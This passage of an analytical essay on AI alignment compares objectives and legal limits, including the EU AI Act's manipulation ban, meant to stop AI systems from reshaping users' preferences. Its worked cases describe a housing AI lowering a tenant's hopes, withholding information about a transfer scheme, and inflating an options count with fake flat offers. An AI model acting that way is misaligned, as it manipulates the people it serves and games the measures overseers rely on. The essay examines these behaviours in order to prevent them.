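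This is the only one of the six objectives that could give the AI a reason both to repair Mina's flat and to get Sunita an equal share, since the designer could choose the hopeful Mina and the Sunita who wants one. But the designer would already have to know which preferences are the right ones. Information alone may not settle that, as with the attempts to repair desire theories. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this for preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that even deciding what counts as full information relies on values from outside the person's preferences.

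### Only what every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every cognitive state θ she could reach,

total score by θ with the AI ≥ total score by θ if the AI does nothing

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one state without becoming worse by the standards of another.

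This works well for Mina. She prefers a dry flat whether she is hopeful or resigned, so the repair passes. Talking her out of her hopes leaves the flat damp, and the conversation doesn't make a damp flat rank any higher under either set of preferences. The system therefore does better by repairing the flat.

For Sunita, equal meals fail the test because her present preferences rank them below eating last. Doing nothing always passes, so the assistant can leave her as she is. It could still offer her iron tablets, which she would presumably welcome whether or not she wanted an equal share. The rule therefore allows the assistant to treat her anaemia while leaving her place in the family unchanged.

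The rule that stops the AI from converting Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, since her scores are the same as his. It may also become stricter as AI systems become more persuasive, because any preferences the AI could create in a person, however strange, can block an action. If the system could turn Mina into someone who loves the smell of mould and can't bear builders, that imaginary Mina's preferences would block the repair. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing useful passes the test, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

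### Limits on how far people change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose to limit the influence instead of forbidding it. They compare the preferences we would expect a person to have at step t if she uses the AI with those we would expect under some baseline, and call the distance between them Δ(t). An AI's policy is acceptable only if

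Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step

B is the limit on total influence over the whole period, and δmax is the most her preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time.

Suppose we describe Mina's preferences by her aspiration level alone, which would stay at 6 without the system. With δmax = 1 and B = 6, the system could hold her aspirations at 5 for six months, or at 5.5 for a year. It could therefore never gain more than 1 point of satisfaction by lowering her aspirations, and any further gain would have to come from repairs.

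But the formula needs work. Kanwal and Tran present δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. It allows a sudden drop from 6 to 5, and forbids a drop to 4 even if it takes ten years. The budget also penalizes lasting changes, including good ones. A woman who learns to read with an AI tutor may want different things for the rest of her life, and that change would use up some of the budget every month. Finally, the formula compares averages. If researchers estimated the averages from many tenants together, a system that lowered Mina's hopes and raised her neighbour's might seem to have influenced nobody.

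What counts as influence depends largely on the baseline, which needn't be a life without any intervention. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor. We could compare the housing system with a conscientious housing officer, who would tell Mina about the transfer scheme. If the system kept quiet about it, her hopes would be lower than they would have been with the officer. Its silence would then count as influence, which it doesn't under the definition that compares the AI with doing nothing.

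They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm. Sunita's preferences do, so we could compare her assistant with a good health worker instead. But to set that baseline, we have to decide how far a good health worker would try to change her mind, and the formula doesn't specify that.

Kanwal and Tran also propose four other requirements. The most useful here is that an AI shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate. That would stop the system from telling Mina that a transfer is unrealistic when it isn't, and would let Sunita's assistant correct any mistakes about anaemia. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements, such as whether a wife should eat last. Another requirement is that the person should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end, which Mina would do if she had resigned herself to her situation.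 A third is that her preferences shouldn't conflict too much. If Mina gave up hope, that could help the system meet this requirement, because she would no longer be torn between wanting to move and wanting a quiet life. The last requirement concerns people's options and is closer to Sen's approach.

### The duties of a good assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that AI systems shouldn't simply follow the preferences people reveal by their choices, partly because those preferences may be adaptive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. They think an AI system should meet the standards of its role, much as we expect a doctor to practise good medicine, not just please her patients.

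They suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should admit that it doesn't know exactly what people want, and not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It should put people's values ahead of their passing requests, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers in training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves.

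The housing association could write down what a good housing officer does: reports damp accurately, tells tenants about every scheme they qualify for, and never discourages a justified complaint. If independent reviewers scored the system by these standards, Mina's resignation would not raise its score. Standards of this kind could also permit things that the formal objectives rule out, since a tutor's job includes changing what pupils care about, and a nurse's may include helping a dying man accept that there is no cure.

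However, this protects Mina only if the reviewers look at what the system did. If they just ask tenants whether it behaved like a good housing officer, resigned tenants will say yes.

Someone also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and suggest that on some questions, such as what counts as harmful, the people most at risk should have more say because they tend to know more about the harm. That is a good reason to listen to women who eat last. But as in Sen's public discussions, these women may have adapted, and they might agree that a good assistant stays out of family customs. This problem is less serious for the housing system, because most people who have lived in a damp flat would probably want the officer to report the damp.

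### Counting options instead of satisfaction

We could also reward an AI for what people are able to do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies Nussbaum's version of this idea to AI. Ruan proposes defining an AI system's value by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities.

Suppose the housing association rewards its system for the number of dry flats that each tenant could move into. Mina has none at first. If the system talks her out of wanting to move, she still has none, so its reward doesn't rise.

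But the system can inflate the count by offering one empty flat to forty tenants, which adds forty options although only one household can move. This works only as long as hardly anyone accepts, so the system again has a reason to keep tenants from wanting to move. The association could count each flat once and help a random sample of tenants accept their offers, to see whether they can actually move in.

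The system might then look for flats forty miles away, where they are cheap. The association could count only nearby flats, but it would have to decide what they should be near. Mina may care most about living close to her sister, which isn't on the association's list. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem in schools, where political pressure directs attention to test scores and voters end up debating how to raise them rather than what kind of citizens they want schools to produce.

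A more abstract measure of options might seem to avoid the need for a list. Kanwal and Tran think that when an AI is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve or widen her power to shape her own future. Researchers often measure this power by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. In the simplest case, where each of n actions reliably leads to a different outcome, the measure is

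log₂(n)

By this measure, a choice between a damp flat and a dry one counts as 1 bit, while a choice among a lamp's 1,024 colours counts as 10. An AI could create choices like the lamp's in a virtual world with almost no effort, so we still need someone to say which options matter.

Ruan accepts this and deliberately offers no formula. People would first have to decide whose capabilities count, which parts of life to include, and below what level a loss in one part can't be made up by gains in another. If housing had such a threshold, the system couldn't compensate Mina for the damp with free cinema tickets.

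*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to avoid part of the problem, which is to have AI support human flourishing without choosing a single theory of the good life. This is enough for Mina, since a dry flat is better for her under nearly every theory, but not for Sunita, because a theory based on her desires and one based on her health lead to different conclusions about her meals.

A capability target can still help her. If her family would gladly give her a larger share, she already has the option of eating more, like someone who fasts. If asking for more would start a quarrel, she doesn't really have that option. The assistant would then gain by making the larger share available, for example by planning meals so that there is enough for everyone. It wouldn't have to change her beliefs, but she might go on eating too little.

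### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The law can forbid some of the results of the objectives designers choose. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Significant harm must also result or be reasonably likely. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

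If the housing system falsely told Mina that she had no chance of a transfer, and she stayed in a flat that made her ill, the ban might well apply. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the system only showed her true pictures of worse flats, or had learned through training not to mention the scheme. The effect on her behaviour could be the same, and the ban doesn't require the association to have intended it. But somebody would have to show that the technique was deceptive or purposefully manipulative.

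Now suppose there is no transfer scheme and Mina can do nothing about the damp. The system talks to her until she stops minding it. This changes her preferences but not her behaviour, so the ban doesn't seem to cover it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, noticed this gap in a draft of the Act and proposed also banning the purposeful distortion of preferences. They also pointed out that a change in someone's preferences may lead to harmful behaviour only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour. A lawyer could argue that Mina's cheerful survey answers are behaviour too, but it would be hard to show that giving them had harmed her.

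According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission's guidelines on applying the ban tell authorities to consider how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. These criteria would count against a system that left people resigned for decades. The guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and follows the user's preferences. This is reasonable for film recommendations, but it gives little protection to someone whose preferences have already adapted.

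The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in ThePrint, so authorities and courts may interpret the ban differently. Even a broad interpretation would not protect Sunita, because an assistant that leaves her as she is doesn't distort her behaviour.

### What the safeguards cost

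The case of the dying man shows how much useful help an AI would forgo under each rule. Suppose he still hopes for a cure and at first doesn't want to talk about anything else, but would later be grateful if someone helped him accept his illness.

| The AI's objective or limit | Can it gain by lowering Mina's hopes? | Can it gain by helping Sunita to want more? | Can it help the dying man to accept his illness? |
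|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences | No | No, it gains by keeping her as she is | No |
| Preferences she or he would have had anyway | No | Only if she would have come to want more anyway | Only if he would have accepted it anyway |
| Ban on influence | No | No | No |
| One step ahead | Only if it pleases her at once | Only if it pleases her at once | Only if it comforts him at once |
| A chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
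| Agreement of every possible self | No | No | No |
| Limits on change | Up to the limit | Up to the limit | Up to the limit |
| Standards of a role | Not if reviewers check its conduct | If the standards call for it | Yes |
| Capabilities | Not unless the count can be inflated | No, but it can gain by making food available | It has no reason to |

The strict rules have the fewest drawbacks where an AI can do its job without changing anyone's mind. A housing system, for example, can mend roofs without discussing what tenants ought to expect. The association could reward it for dry walls, which surveyors can measure, and allow it to send only factual messages. The association would lose little beyond some pleasant conversations.

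The same rules would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot nearly useless, because people use them to change how they think. Limits on influence and standards for the role make more sense for these systems, although both rely on human judgement about which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so they would be stricter for one that talks to the same person every day for years than for one that answers a single question.

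Any safeguard also needs someone willing to pay for it. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies often have financial reasons to influence users in ways that conflict with the users' interests. A landlord who saves money when tenants stop asking for repairs has little reason to give an AI system an objective that leads it to request repairs.

Sunita's case is harder. An assistant that isn't allowed to influence her will leave her hungry, but if it is allowed to, it could just as easily teach her to be content with even less. Planning enough food for everyone avoids much of this risk.
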